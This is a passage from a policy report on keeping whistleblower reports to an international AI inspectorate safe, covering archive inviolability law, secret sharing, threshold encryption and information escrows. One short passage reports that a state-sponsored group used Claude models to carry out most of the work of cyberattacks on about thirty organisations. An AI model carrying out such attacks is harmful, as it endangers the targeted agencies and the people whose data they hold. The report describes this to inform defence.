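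Norman and Rasmussen (2022) report in *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* that Iranian officials obtained and annotated confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The evidence comes from an archive that Israeli agents seized in Tehran in 2018. On 19 May 2004, three days before an inspection at a nuclear site in Arak, Iranian intelligence circulated one of the reports among senior officials. It contained satellite images, open-source evidence and 18 questions that the inspectors planned to ask, according to Ynetnews' *Iran used classified UN records to skirt scrutiny of nuclear program*. A memo from the archive attributes 27 pages of IAEA documents to "intelligence methods", which could mean a hack, an intercepted message or a spy.

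David Albright, a former inspector, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Iran used secret U.N. records to evade nuclear probes* that with such records Iran could admit what the agency already knew or was about to find out, and hide the rest more effectively.

One document from the archive appears to show officials preparing a false answer for the IAEA, which was asking about a uranium mine at Gchine that Iran described as a civilian project. According to the Associated Press' *Israel says Iran spied on nuclear inspectors 2 decades ago* (2022), someone asked in a handwritten note for the closing date of the company involved to be changed, because the agency would ask about it, and added "we must hurry".

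Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Gchine Coverup*, examined the company's closure notice. Its typed date was 7 February 2002, but somebody had written above it 8 June 2003, the date Iran gave the agency. Albright and Burkhard found another company's notice from 7 February 2002 with a serial number one lower, so the typed date was probably genuine. The later date made it look as though the company had worked on the mine for a civilian agency until 2003.

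The IAEA's 2025 finding supports the claim that Iran collected the agency's documents, but the evidence for what Iran did with the stolen questions is weaker. Israel's prime minister released some of the documents while campaigning against a revived nuclear deal, and the Associated Press could not immediately authenticate them.

A stolen list of planned questions could be nearly as dangerous as a stolen report from a source. If the invented lab learned three days ahead that inspectors would ask about March, it could alter the logs and start looking for whoever had talked about that month. The inspectorate should therefore protect its inspection plans as closely as its reports. Collecting the same standard records at every site would also help, because a stolen plan would then reveal much less.

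### Pressure through suppliers

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the ICC's prosecutor. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled his e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court during the process that disconnected the sanctioned official. The two versions are compatible if only Khan lost his account, but they leave open who decided to disconnect him.

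In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The case for the change is stronger now that US sanctions cover the whole court, because American companies may need their government's permission to serve it.

Open-source software reduces this dependence because an organisation can run it on its own machines and keep using it if the supplier withdraws. The organisation then has to install security fixes itself, which the UN failed to do in 2019. A large cloud company would probably install them faster, and after the 2023 attack the ICC announced that it would make greater use of cloud technology. But a government can order the cloud company to disclose files. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could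 not guarantee that French data would never go to the US authorities without France's consent.

An inspectorate could reasonably accept that risk for job advertisements and travel bookings. It should not keep reports from sources on a cloud server or an ordinary office server, whichever company wrote the software.

### What AI-assisted hacking changes

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude models to attack about thirty organisations, including government agencies. The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and the model sometimes invented passwords that did not work. By late 2026 models are much better at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks.

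Most directly, AI models let a state make many more break-in attempts. Suppose each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success. Twenty attempts a year give an 18% chance of at least one break-in, while 200 give 87%. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they would have to cut the success rate of each attempt to 0.1% to bring the overall chance back to 18%. These figures are invented, and repeated attempts against the same system are not fully independent, but they show why a defence that was adequate in 2019 may be inadequate now.

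Attackers also need less time to exploit a flaw once a fix is published. The fix shows them which part of the program was faulty, and an AI model can help them work out how to exploit it in copies that nobody has updated. The UN's one-month deadline for installing fixes would now be far too long even if its staff met it. An inspectorate should install critical fixes within a day, or disconnect the server until it can.

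AI also lets a state use stolen files sooner. Several hundred gigabytes of documents in many languages might once have taken a team of analysts months to read. A model can search them for phrases that match a lab's internal files, much as OpenAI reportedly does with news stories, and then list the employees who had access to those files. The inspectorate may therefore have little time to warn a source between the theft of a report and the first interrogation.

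AI helps much less with stealing files from a machine that has no network connection, because somebody still has to bribe a person with access, tamper with equipment or enter the room. The inspectorate should assume that anything it keeps on a connected server will be stolen, and focus on making sure that the theft would expose nobody.

### Keeping less, and keeping it offline

The Red Cross needs names to trace missing relatives, but an inspectorate rarely needs to know who wrote a report. It should avoid storing sources' names, internet addresses, telephone numbers and exact login times.

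Deleting reports early limits how many a thief can take. If thieves have a 5% chance each year of getting into the archive, a report kept for 30 years has a 79% chance of being exposed to a break-in, against 5% for one kept for a year. At 3,000 reports a year, an archive that keeps everything for ten years holds 30,000 reports, while one that deletes them after 90 days holds about 740. Reports in open cases need to be kept longer, and inspectors may need an original to check a hash, but most reports never become cases.

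The remaining reports should be kept on the triage unit's offline machines. The unit also needs its own passwords and administrators, separate from those of the rest of the inspectorate. In the UN attack, the intruders reached the human rights office in Geneva through one neglected server in Vienna. Intruders could likewise get to well-protected source files through the public relations department's server if the two were connected. The server that receives new reports has to stay online, so the unit should move each message to an offline machine and then delete it from the server.

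The inspectorate should also assume that somebody is watching its building. The triage unit should have no Wi-Fi, and readers should leave their phones outside. Sources should never visit the building. An observer in a hotel car park could see a team of inspectors leave for the airport, so teams should set out from different places and sometimes make decoy trips.

### Warning sources after a breach

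After it was attacked in 2023, the ICC promised to contact people immediately and directly if it found that the attackers had obtained their data. The Red Cross also used public notices. Ten days after the discovery of the 2022 breach, the French Red Cross told people in *Cyber security incident and data breach affecting data hosted by ICRC servers* (2022) that outsiders might have accessed their information, although it was still working out what that meant for them.

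An inspectorate that keeps no contact details cannot telephone its sources, and a call could expose them. It can leave a warning in the anonymous inbox, but a source who logs in once a week would see it three and a half days late on average. A source who never logs in again after reporting would not see it at all.

A public announcement reaches these sources through the news, so they need not contact the inspectorate. But the state also learns from it when to watch them. If only twelve people knew about a hidden training run and one of them wipes a laptop or books a flight the morning after the announcement, the government has a new suspect. The reporting form should therefore explain how the inspectorate will announce a breach and what sources should do when it does. It might advise them to stay off the channel, avoid sudden changes in their habits, and use travel they had already planned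 if they have to leave.

The announcement should give a broad range of dates, such as "reports received between January and June", so that sources who reported outside those dates can stop worrying. It should never name a country or lab. The inspectorate should publish it as soon as it cannot rule out that an intruder copied reports, even though investigators may prefer to keep watching the intruder. A false alarm would frighten people and might discourage new reports, but five months of silence could give a security service time to question everyone on its list.

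Some sources will have given their names because they wanted help to leave. The triage unit should agree with them in advance on an innocent-looking message from an ordinary sender that will be their signal to leave, and on where they will go. A single theft could expose dozens of these people. If a breach identified 50 sources, the 40 relocation places a year suggested earlier would leave ten families without a place, so the agreement should reserve extra places for such an emergency.

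A state that steals files may also publish them. According to the US Department of Justice, the GRU's conspirators released private or medical information about some 250 athletes from almost 30 countries, after altering some of the documents. An inspected state could similarly mix forged reports with genuine ones, hoping that the inspectorate would denounce the forgeries and so confirm that the rest were real. The inspectorate should refuse to comment on whether any published report is real.

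## Legal protection of an international organisation's archives and data

An inspectorate can refuse to confirm that a stolen report is genuine only if no court can order it to answer. International organisations rely on the inviolability of archives for protection from such orders. Under this rule, no state may search or seize an organisation's files or compel anyone to produce them.

### What the treaties protect

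The standard wording comes from the *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* (1946). Section 4 makes the UN's archives, and all documents "belonging to it or held by it", inviolable "wherever located". Lawyers often quote this alongside the phrase "by whomsoever held", which comes from Sections 2 and 3, on property and assets. Its absence from Section 4 could matter when a company stores the files. The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Criminal Court* avoids this doubt by applying both phrases to archives, and it also covers materials "being sent to or from the Court".

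The agreement for the International Atomic Energy Agency (1959) copies the UN's wording on archives almost exactly and adds protection for the papers of experts who serve as inspectors, but it binds only members that accept it separately. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives stronger protection during inspections, because its annex binds every party to treat an inspection team's papers as inviolable, like a diplomat's. The chemical weapons body's other privileges depend on separate agreements with the Netherlands and other members. An AI agreement should put all its protection for archives in the main treaty, so that no state can join without accepting it.

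Inviolability of archives is easy to confuse with other protections. Immunity from suit prevents a court from hearing a case against the organisation, but it doesn't protect a document that comes up in a case between other people. Inviolability of premises keeps the police out of the organisation's building, but it doesn't protect a laptop in a hotel. Data protection law gives individuals rights against whoever holds their data, such as the right to have it deleted, whereas inviolability of archives gives the organisation a right against states. Many international organisations follow their own privacy rules instead of national law, so a source who wanted a file deleted might not be able to go to court.

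### The World Bank's files in Canada

Canada's Supreme Court considered the rule in 2016. The World Bank's integrity office had investigated allegations that executives of a Canadian engineering company tried to bribe officials in Bangladesh to win a bridge contract. It gave whistleblowers' e-mails and its own reports to the Canadian police, who used them to obtain permission for wiretaps. The accused then asked for more of the Bank's files to challenge the wiretaps. *Does the Inviolability of Archives Lead to a Catch-22 Situation?* (Kaiser 2017) explains that the trial judge granted the request partly on the ground that the Bank could not share some relevant documents and withhold others.

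The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. It ruled that the World Bank had not waived immunity for the rest of its documents by sharing some voluntarily, according to Canadian Lawyer's *SCC strikes down subpoena of World Bank employees*. The Bank and the Canadian government had argued that if Canadian courts could demand the files, other countries might also demand files in order to persecute tipsters, according to The Daily Star's *Padma bridge case*.

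The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association argued that the files could contain evidence that would clear the accused. Kaiser accepts that withholding files may cause a prosecution to fail, but objects to letting national courts weigh the rule against national interests. The Bank's main lending arm had 189 member states, and if each could make its own exceptions, little of the rule would remain. It is better for an inspectorate to deal with unfairness through the independent judge proposed earlier than to let the accused state's courts open its files.

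### Stolen and leaked documents in English courts

The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that tried to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985. In *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd* (No 2), it intervened in a dispute between trading firms to keep its documents out of evidence. The defendants argued that inviolability bound only the host state's officials, so even a thief could use a stolen document in court. The House of Lords rejected this argument because a court that accepted the document would be condoning the theft.

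The Council gained little from winning that argument, because the protection applied only if the recipient of a document knew that the supplier had no authority to hand it over. The Lords treated the disputed documents as supplied with authority. A document that an organisation deliberately gives to an outsider is no longer protected in the outsider's hands. The same is true of a copy sent to a member government, because the organisation is legally separate from its members.

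The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018) concerned a leaked American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks had obtained and newspapers had published. Olivier Bancoult, who leads a group of exiled Chagos Islanders, argued that Britain had created a marine reserve around the islands to stop the islanders from returning. He wanted to question British officials about the cable, in which the US embassy in London had apparently recorded a conversation with them.

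All seven judges held that the court below should have admitted the cable, for two main reasons. First, the embassy had sent it to Washington and elsewhere without conditions, and nobody had shown that the leaked copy came from the embassy's own archive. Second, its contents were already public. Bancoult still lost, because five of the seven thought admitting the cable could not have changed the outcome.

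This judgment leaves an inspectorate with three difficulties:

- **Copies sent to governments.** Lord Sumption's test was whether the embassy's staff controlled access to a document, either directly or through the terms on which they had passed it on. Lady Hale added that confidentiality markings could preserve control, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary. An inspectorate should therefore never send a government a document without written conditions.
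- **Publication.** A state that stole a report could have an intermediary publish it, then argue that it was no longer inviolable. Lord Sumption left open whether the person who violated an archive could benefit from publishing it.
- **State security.** Lord Mance allowed for exceptions in extraordinary circumstances. In 1946 a Canadian court had convicted a man of passing secrets to the Soviet Union, using documents that a defector had taken from the Soviet embassy. The appeal judges upheld this on the controversial ground that a state may protect itself. A government that regards a report to the inspectorate as espionage would make the same argument.

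Both English cases applied the rules for diplomatic archives, which British law had extended to the Tin Council. Courts elsewhere need not follow them.

### A foreign warrant for cloud data

Since 2018, the US CLOUD Act has required American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid order, even if the server is abroad. If an inspectorate stores files on an American company's server in Ireland, and the United States has accepted a clause like the UN's, the files are inviolable "wherever located" and an American judge should refuse to order their disclosure. But the order would be addressed to the company, and a court can forbid the company to tell its customer, in which case the inspectorate would not know to object.

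If only the inspectorate has the encryption keys, the cloud company can hand over the files only in unreadable form. The inspectorate also has a stronger claim to control the files under Lord Sumption's test, which he applied to electronic files as well as paper. The company's login records would still be readable, which is another reason to keep sources' reports off commercial clouds, as recommended earlier.

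A state has no duties under a treaty it never joined. In 1988, a court in New York held that the International Tin Council's claim to immunity had no basis in American law. The United States had not joined the tin agreement then in force, and the Council's status under British law did not give it immunity in the United States.

Even a member state's courts may need a national law before they can apply the treaty, and that law can protect less than the treaty does. Britain's rules for the European Union's military staff protect archives only when they are on premises the staff use or in the possession of an authorised staff member, so archives on a cloud server would probably not be protected. In the United States, the president can grant an organisation protection under a 1945 law and later withdraw that protection.

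### Which copies of a report are protected?

In this example, one of the twelve people at the invented lab sends a report about the hidden run and receives a reply. The table applies the treaties' wording to this case, assuming the lab's state has accepted the treaties. Several answers are uncertain because no court seems to have ruled on such a case.

| Copy or record | UN wording | International Criminal Court wording |
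|---|---|---|
| Draft on the source's laptop | Not protected | Not protected |
| Report on its way to the inspectorate | Doubtful | Protected |
| Internet provider's record of the connection | Not protected | Not protected |
| Report on the inspectorate's own server | Protected | Protected |
| Encrypted copy at a hosting company | Probably protected | Protected |
| Reply on the source's phone | Probably not protected | Doubtful |

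The UN convention's wording leaves a gap before a report arrives, when the inspectorate does not hold it and may not own it. The convention also forbids censorship of the organisation's official correspondence, but a state could deny that a stranger's message is official. The court's wording closes this gap, though the police can still read a draft on the source's laptop before the source sends it.

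Under the English cases, the source's copy of a reply from the inspectorate is probably no longer part of the archives, because the inspectorate sent it deliberately. A prosecutor could use that copy to prove that the two had been in contact, even though the inspectorate's own copy remained inviolable. Replies should therefore be short, and the source should delete them after reading.

### Why the source is not covered

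States grant these protections so that an organisation can do its work independently. Even its own staff have immunity only for that purpose. Section 20 of the UN convention requires the Secretary-General to waive an official's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. A source has no immunity, so the inspected state can use the lab's access logs and a seized phone to prosecute an engineer who made a report, without asking the inspectorate for anything.

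The law can protect documents while leaving a source open to prosecution, as a dispute between Timor-Leste and Australia shows. In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of a lawyer for Timor-Leste, which was accusing Australia of bugging its cabinet offices during negotiations over oil and gas. The International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep the seized documents sealed, and Australia returned them in 2015. But Australia also prosecuted Witness K, the former intelligence officer who had revealed the bugging, and in 2021 he received a suspended prison sentence. The documents belonged to a state rather than an international organisation, but an organisation's source could face the same outcome.

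The inspectorate could try to extend its immunity to sources by appointing them as experts. Under the UN convention, experts on UN missions cannot be arrested or prosecuted for what they say or write in that role. In 1989 the International Court of Justice advised that this protected Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian expert on human rights, even against Romania, which had stopped him from travelling to present his work. But a government cannot respect an expert's immunity without knowing who the expert is. A source who kept the appointment secret until the police came could claim immunity only by admitting to being a source.

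### Data embassies

Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg, in case an attack or invasion makes those at home unusable. This "data embassy" is a server room without diplomats, so the ordinary law on embassies does not clearly cover it. The two countries therefore signed an agreement in 2017. Under it, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the room without Estonia's consent, and the equipment and data are immune from search and seizure.

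The International Committee of the Red Cross opened a delegation for cyberspace in Luxembourg in 2022. It uses the delegation mainly to research and test secure digital services. Its agreement with Luxembourg gives this work legal protection.

An organisation whose archives are already inviolable gains less from a data embassy agreement than Estonia did. The main benefits are that a rented room in someone else's data centre counts as the organisation's premises, and that the host state explicitly accepts that the servers and data are protected. An inspectorate would also have a second site if its main host became hostile. But the agreement binds only the host state, which could still tap the cables or cut the power, and each extra copy gives spies another target. The second site should hold only files that the inspectorate must not lose, encrypted, with the keys kept elsewhere.

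### Does the law matter if states spy anyway?

Sceptics argue that a treaty won't deter a state willing to hack an inspectorate. Intruders copied UN files in 2019 even though the files were legally inviolable. Spies seldom leave enough evidence for a legal claim, and a powerful state can ignore a ruling against it. On this view, the inspectorate should focus on encryption and on deleting reports.

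Legal protection doesn't prevent secret theft, but without it a state wouldn't need to steal. Police in the host state could arrive with a warrant, a litigant could demand the files, and a supplier would have no legal ground to refuse an order. The Canadian case shows that a court may obey the rule even when this weakens a prosecution in its own country. The law can also make stolen files less useful, since a court that follows the English cases would refuse to admit an unpublished report that the prosecution knew was stolen. An inspectorate therefore needs legal protection against open demands as well as technical precautions against theft.

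### Clauses for the founding treaty

The treaty should contain at least these provisions:

1. **Scope.** The archives include all documents and data that the inspectorate owns or holds, or that anyone is sending to or from it, wherever they are and whoever holds them.
2. **Copies.** Documents that the inspectorate gives to a government remain its property and stay inviolable. The government must return or destroy them on request.
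3. **Theft and publication.** Neither ends the protection, and no court or agency may use the documents against anyone.
4. **No exceptions.** States may not invoke national security or a criminal investigation, and the inspectorate's head may not waive the protection of sources' files.
5. **Suppliers.** A state that wants data must ask the inspectorate and may not order a supplier to disclose it. Suppliers may always tell the inspectorate about such an order.
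6. **National law.** Each state must make these rules binding on its courts before it joins, without reservations. They continue to apply to existing files if the state leaves or the inspectorate closes.
7. **Host state.** The host must protect the inspectorate's buildings and networks against others as well as stay out itself. Dikker Hupkes (2009), in *Protection and Effective Functioning of International Organizations*, finds that Dutch agreements with organisations set different standards of protection, and that some contain no explicit duty. Where an agreement assumes consent to enter in an emergency such as a fire, it should exclude the rooms that hold sources' files.
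8. **Disputes.** The International Court of Justice decides them, but cannot order the inspectorate to reveal a source. The nuclear agency's agreement lets a state withhold a privilege after a finding of abuse; an AI agreement should not allow this for archives.
9. **Sources.** Contacting the inspectorate is not an offence, and no state may use a source's drafts, messages or connection records to prove it. A government that is hiding a violation may ignore this clause, but it would help a source whose case reached an independent court.

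## Splitting the keys to evidence among several custodians

If the inspectorate's head holds the only decryption key, he or she can show a source's report to a government for money or under threat, even if a treaty forbids it. The inspectorate can prevent this by splitting the key among several custodians, people or institutions that each hold one share. If any three of five shares are enough to decrypt a report, one corrupt custodian cannot open it alone, and it stays readable if a careless custodian loses a share.

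### Shamir's secret sharing

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key, based on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. It is better than cutting the key into, say, five pieces, because each piece would reveal a fifth of the key and losing one would make the other four useless.

Suppose that any three of five custodians should be able to recover the secret number 7. A dealer picks two random numbers, 5 and 3, and uses them to build the curve

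*f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x* + 3*x*² (mod 13).

"Mod 13" means the arithmetic wraps around at 13, so 15 becomes 2. The secret is the curve's value at *x* = 0, and each custodian gets the value at a different point.

| Custodian | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 5 + 3 = 15 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 + 10 + 12 = 29 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 + 15 + 27 = 49 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 + 20 + 48 = 75 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 + 25 + 75 = 107 | 3 |

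To recover the secret, three custodians multiply their shares by fixed numbers that depend only on which three take part, and add the results. For the first three custodians the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 1 × 10 = 7.

Two custodians together learn nothing about the secret. The first two can work out that the secret is the third share minus 3, but the third share could be any number from 0 to 12, and so could the secret. Even a quantum computer would not help them. Real systems do the same arithmetic with numbers of about 77 digits.

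### Threshold encryption

To use a key split in this way, somebody has to combine three shares on one computer. Whoever controls that computer can copy the key and open every report in the archive. Threshold encryption avoids this because the custodians use their shares separately and never assemble the key.

Let the secret be *s* and the public key *F* = *g*ˢ, in the kind of mathematical system that the SecureDrop Protocol uses. The software that encrypts a report picks a random number *x*, attaches *X* = *g*ˣ to the report and locks it with a key computed from *F*ˣ. Since *F*ˣ equals *X*ˢ, anyone who can calculate *X*ˢ can open the report. In the example, the first three custodians raise *X* to the power of their shares and send the triage unit *X*², *X*³ and *X*¹⁰. The unit combines these answers with the same multipliers as before, now used as powers:

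(*X*²)³ · (*X*³)⁻³ · *X*¹⁰ = *X*⁶⁻⁹⁺¹⁰ = *X*⁷.

The result opens only that report, and the next report needs three new answers. The custodians see only *X*, from which they can learn nothing about the contents. A quantum computer could break this form of encryption, though not Shamir's scheme, so the inspectorate should add a second, quantum-resistant layer.

The dealer who chose the secret could have kept a copy. To do without a dealer, each custodian makes up a random curve and sends every other custodian one point on it. Each then adds the points it receives to a point from its own curve to get its share. If the five curves start at 4, 9, 1, 12 and 7, the secret is their sum, 33, which is 7 modulo 13, and nobody has calculated it. The custodians also have to check that the others sent consistent points. These protocols are easy to get wrong. According to a research summary from IACR (2024),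 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, one of the few complete published versions for elections is insecure.

Custodians can renew their shares without changing the key. They jointly create a random curve that starts at 0, such as 4*x* + *x*², and each adds its point on that curve to its old share. The first three shares change from 2, 3 and 10 to 7, 2 and 5, which still give 7 modulo 13. A thief who combined the first custodian's old share with the new shares of the other two would get 5 instead of 7. Thieves therefore have to steal three shares between one renewal and the next, provided the custodians delete the old ones.

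### Theft against loss

Requiring more shares to reconstruct the key makes it harder to steal but easier to lose. The table assumes that each year every custodian has a 10% chance of letting a spy obtain its share and a 5% chance of losing it, and that all these events are independent.

| Shares needed | Chance that a spy gets enough | Chance that too few survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 5% |
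| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.02% |

Requiring all five shares almost rules out theft, but it leaves the archive with nearly a one in four chance of becoming unreadable within a year. Requiring a bare majority keeps both risks low. Using seven custodians instead of five lowers both further, but the inspectorate then has to find two more it can trust.

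Renewal matters more as the years pass. If the custodians never renewed their shares, a spy would have a 77% chance of collecting three of the five within ten years. Yearly renewal would reduce this to about 8%.

The weakest assumption is that the custodians are independent. If three of the five are such close allies that a government able to persuade one can persuade all three, the yearly chance of theft is 10%, the same as with a single key. If all five run the same program, a 2% chance that attackers find a flaw in it would raise the risk of theft from 0.9% to 2.8%, and a faulty update could erase every share at once. The custodians should therefore run programs written by different teams on different kinds of hardware.

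### The cryptographers who lost a key

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the people who invented these methods, could not count the ballots in its own election after a month of voting because one trustee had irretrievably lost his part of the decryption key. The election was for seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*, and used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and the association required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to decide the result or read individual votes. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the association's statement.

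The trustee resigned, and the association reran the election from 21 November to 20 December, this time requiring only two of the three keys, according to NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own Election Results*. The association also promised clearer written procedures for trustees, the technology news site DIGIT.FYI reports.

Under the table's assumptions, the change reduces the chance of losing the result from 14% to 0.7%. But any two trustees can now collude, which defeats the original aim. Using five trustees with a threshold of three would have prevented any two from colluding successfully, and the result could still have been recovered if two keys were lost.

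Losing a key would harm an inspectorate more than it harmed the association, which could ask its members to vote again. A source may have deleted the evidence and never log in again. The custodians should therefore decrypt a test report together every month. If one of them has lost its share of the key, the others will find out while they can still replace the share.

### Who should hold the shares

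*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) proposes a system in which several organisations jointly hold sealed accusations. The design calls for organisations that have independent interests and span different political and geographic domains, so that one adversary cannot easily attack a majority of them. An AI inspectorate could choose from four kinds of custodian.

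| Custodian | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| State without a frontier lab | Can guard a share with its own security service | May trade it for a favour from a powerful ally |
| Court | Has experience of secrecy and of disputes over access | May be slow; sanctions can disrupt an international court, and new laws can bind a national one |
| University | Employs people who understand the cryptography | Has open buildings and often depends on government money |
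| The inspectorate | Can answer at once | Already holds the encrypted reports, so a corrupt official needs only two more shares |

*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) disputes that spreading trust makes people feel safer. It describes the software of a nonprofit that matches reports of sexual assault, and defends making a single organisation responsible. It argues that people find it hard to know whom to hold accountable in a group, and that whoever rewards the members for taking part may gain influence over them. The nonprofit can reasonably ask for trust because it is independent of the people its users accuse. But the governments an inspectorate inspects would also fund and oversee it, so splitting the key is worth the extra complexity. The reporting form should still name the custodians and explain in two sentences what they can and cannot do.

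If any *t* of *n* shares can open a report, any *n* − *t* + 1 custodians can block access by refusing to help. With a threshold of five out of five, each custodian has a veto. With three out of five, any three custodians can open a report or block access to it, so two allies can do neither.

A government can order a custodian on its territory to surrender its share. Legal immunity for the custodian's premises would help it refuse, but the other custodians shouldn't rely on that. If a custodian reports a raid or misses a daily check-in, the other four should renew their shares without it, which makes its share useless.

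**Urgent access.** Custodians will not always be available. If each has a 60% chance of answering within an hour, at least three of the five will do so 68% of the time, but all five only 8% of the time. The first reading is therefore better done without them. The triage unit's two readers can open new reports with their own keys, re-encrypt them under the custodians' key within a week, delete the first copies and then replace their own keys. An emergency master key would also avoid the delay, but a spy who obtained it would not need any of the custodians' keys. At 3,000 reports a year, a spy who obtained both readers' keys would find about 58 reports, compared with about 740 in an archive that keeps everything for 90 days.

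**A share for the inspected state.** The United States and China may each demand a share to make sure the inspectorate does not forge or bury reports. With one share out of five, neither could open or block anything alone. But a hostile state with one share needs only two of the other four, which raises the chance of theft from 0.9% to 5.2%. If both states held shares and pooled them, the chance would be 27%. Each state with a share would also see every request to open a report, and an inspection a week after a request would suggest that the inspectors were acting on a report. States with frontier labs should therefore not hold shares, but they should be able to object to a proposed custodian and have experts check the software.

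A sensible set of five custodians would be the inspectorate, a court, a university and two states without frontier labs, each in a different country. No more than two of them should depend on the same great power.

### Showing that nobody has altered the evidence

An accused state may claim that the inspectorate wrote a report after an inspection to justify the inspection. The inspectorate cannot rebut that claim with encryption, so it needs a chain of custody, a record of who held the evidence and what they did with it from its arrival to its destruction.

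When a report arrives, the software should start the record by hashing the report together with a long random number, and should store that number with the report. A lab that obtained the hash then could not match it to one employee's marked copy.

A hash alone does not show when it was made, so the inspectorate can get a trusted timestamp by sending the hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. The service never receives the report, and its signature proves only that the report existed by that time, not that it is true. Separate requests would reveal when each report arrived, so the inspectorate should combine the day's hashes into one and send the result every midnight, even when there are no reports.

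An access log records who opened each report. If every entry includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can change an old entry without causing a mismatch with the hash stored in the next. Threshold encryption makes the log hard to evade, because anyone who wants to open an archived report has to ask three custodians, and each keeps its own copy of the log. The entries should identify reports only by random numbers.

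Destruction is harder to prove than access, since nobody can show that no copy exists. A partial solution is to create a new threshold key each quarter and re-encrypt the reports in open cases under it. When the other reports are due for deletion, the custodians delete their shares of the old key. Once three of the five have done so, the two shares left are too few to decrypt the reports, including any copies stolen earlier. The inspectorate has to trust those three to have kept no backup.

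### Reports that stay sealed until others match

Custodians can also keep the inspectorate itself from reading a report. In an information escrow, a source deposits a report that stays sealed until a condition is met, usually that somebody else submits a matching report.

In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed escrows mainly for reporting sexual harassment. The first person to accuse a harasser risks retaliation and disbelief, so every victim may wait for another to go first. With an escrow, no victim has to make an accusation alone. Depositors also don't know whether anyone has reported before them, so the second report is less likely to copy the first.

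Ayres and Unkovic simulated an escrow that keeps each report sealed until a second report accuses the same person. In the simulation, professors each harass up to four students. After informally asking professors and students, Ayres and Unkovic assumed that one victim in ten would complain directly and that 15% of those who would otherwise stay silent would use the escrow. Adding the escrow raised the chance that a harasser would face an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. But nearly 75% of deposited reports were never matched, and when release required three reports instead of two, 97.1% stayed sealed. When 70% of victims were willing to complain directly, the escrow slightly reduced investigations because some of them deposited a report instead. Ayres and Unkovic conclude that escrows work best where few people report and more than one person knows of the wrongdoing.

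Callisto put the idea into practice on American campuses. Its 2018 design uses Shamir's scheme with a threshold of two. The software converts the accused person's phone number or social media address into a straight line, which is the same for everyone who names that person. Each report contains one point on the line. Two different points reveal the line, which gives the key to both reports. Only outside lawyers can then read them. A user who reports the same person twice from one account produces the same point both times, so they cannot unlock their own report that way.

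The conversion depends on a secret that Callisto splits between two servers with different administrators. If Callisto lost the secret, new reports could never match old ones. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who obtained it could try every possible name. An AI inspectorate would be much more exposed to this search because there are so few labs. With 20 labs and ten kinds of violation, a thief would need only 200 guesses to find out which lab each sealed report accused, and of what.

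Callisto's early users were six times more likely to report an assault, according to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026). The true effect is probably smaller, because people who seek out such a service are already considering a report. Callisto later stopped relying on universities to adopt it, and since October 2023 anyone with an American university e-mail address has been able to use it.

The Rendezvous Protocol, which Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built for the whistleblower collective Psst, adapts the idea to employers. Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, describes how it works:

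1. The source's device encrypts the report for its eventual recipient, such as a lawyer at Psst.
2. The device splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers that different organisations run.
3. The source adds proof of employment and a tag naming the company and the issue, such as "AI safety".
4. When enough reports have the same tag, each server independently sends its fragments to the recipient.
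5. The recipient's device needs fragments from only some of the servers. It reassembles the report and decrypts it.

A single dishonest server cannot expose a report by releasing its fragment early or destroy one by withholding it, and the recipient can identify a server that sends a forged fragment. Several colluding servers would still have only an encrypted report. The protocol is a prototype. Psst's live service offers a simpler option that lets people deposit information and ask to be contacted only if somebody else raises a similar concern (Psst's *Safe*). AIWI advises that Psst may not suit cases involving classified information, which could exclude the source at the invented lab.

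### Would an escrow help the twelve?

An escrow helps an inspectorate only if it makes people much more willing to report. In the earlier example, if each of the twelve people who know about the hidden run has a 1% chance of reporting directly, the inspectorate has an 11% chance of hearing about it. Suppose an escrow raises each person's chance of reporting to 5%. The chance that at least two of them make a deposit is still only 12%, so the fivefold increase barely makes up for requiring two matching reports. If release requires three reports, the chance falls to 2%.

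Requiring tags to match would reduce these figures further. Two engineers reporting the same run might choose different tags, such as "undeclared training" and "false power records", and both reports would stay sealed. Using a single broad tag for each lab would avoid this, but it would also match some unrelated complaints.

Requiring matching reports can also put anonymous sources under more suspicion, whereas two people who openly accuse a harasser make each other more credible. If the government knows that inspectors act only on matching reports, it can infer from an inspection prompted by reports that at least two of the twelve talked, and its average suspicion of each rises from 8.3% to 17%. The inspectorate should therefore never make matching a general condition for an inspection.

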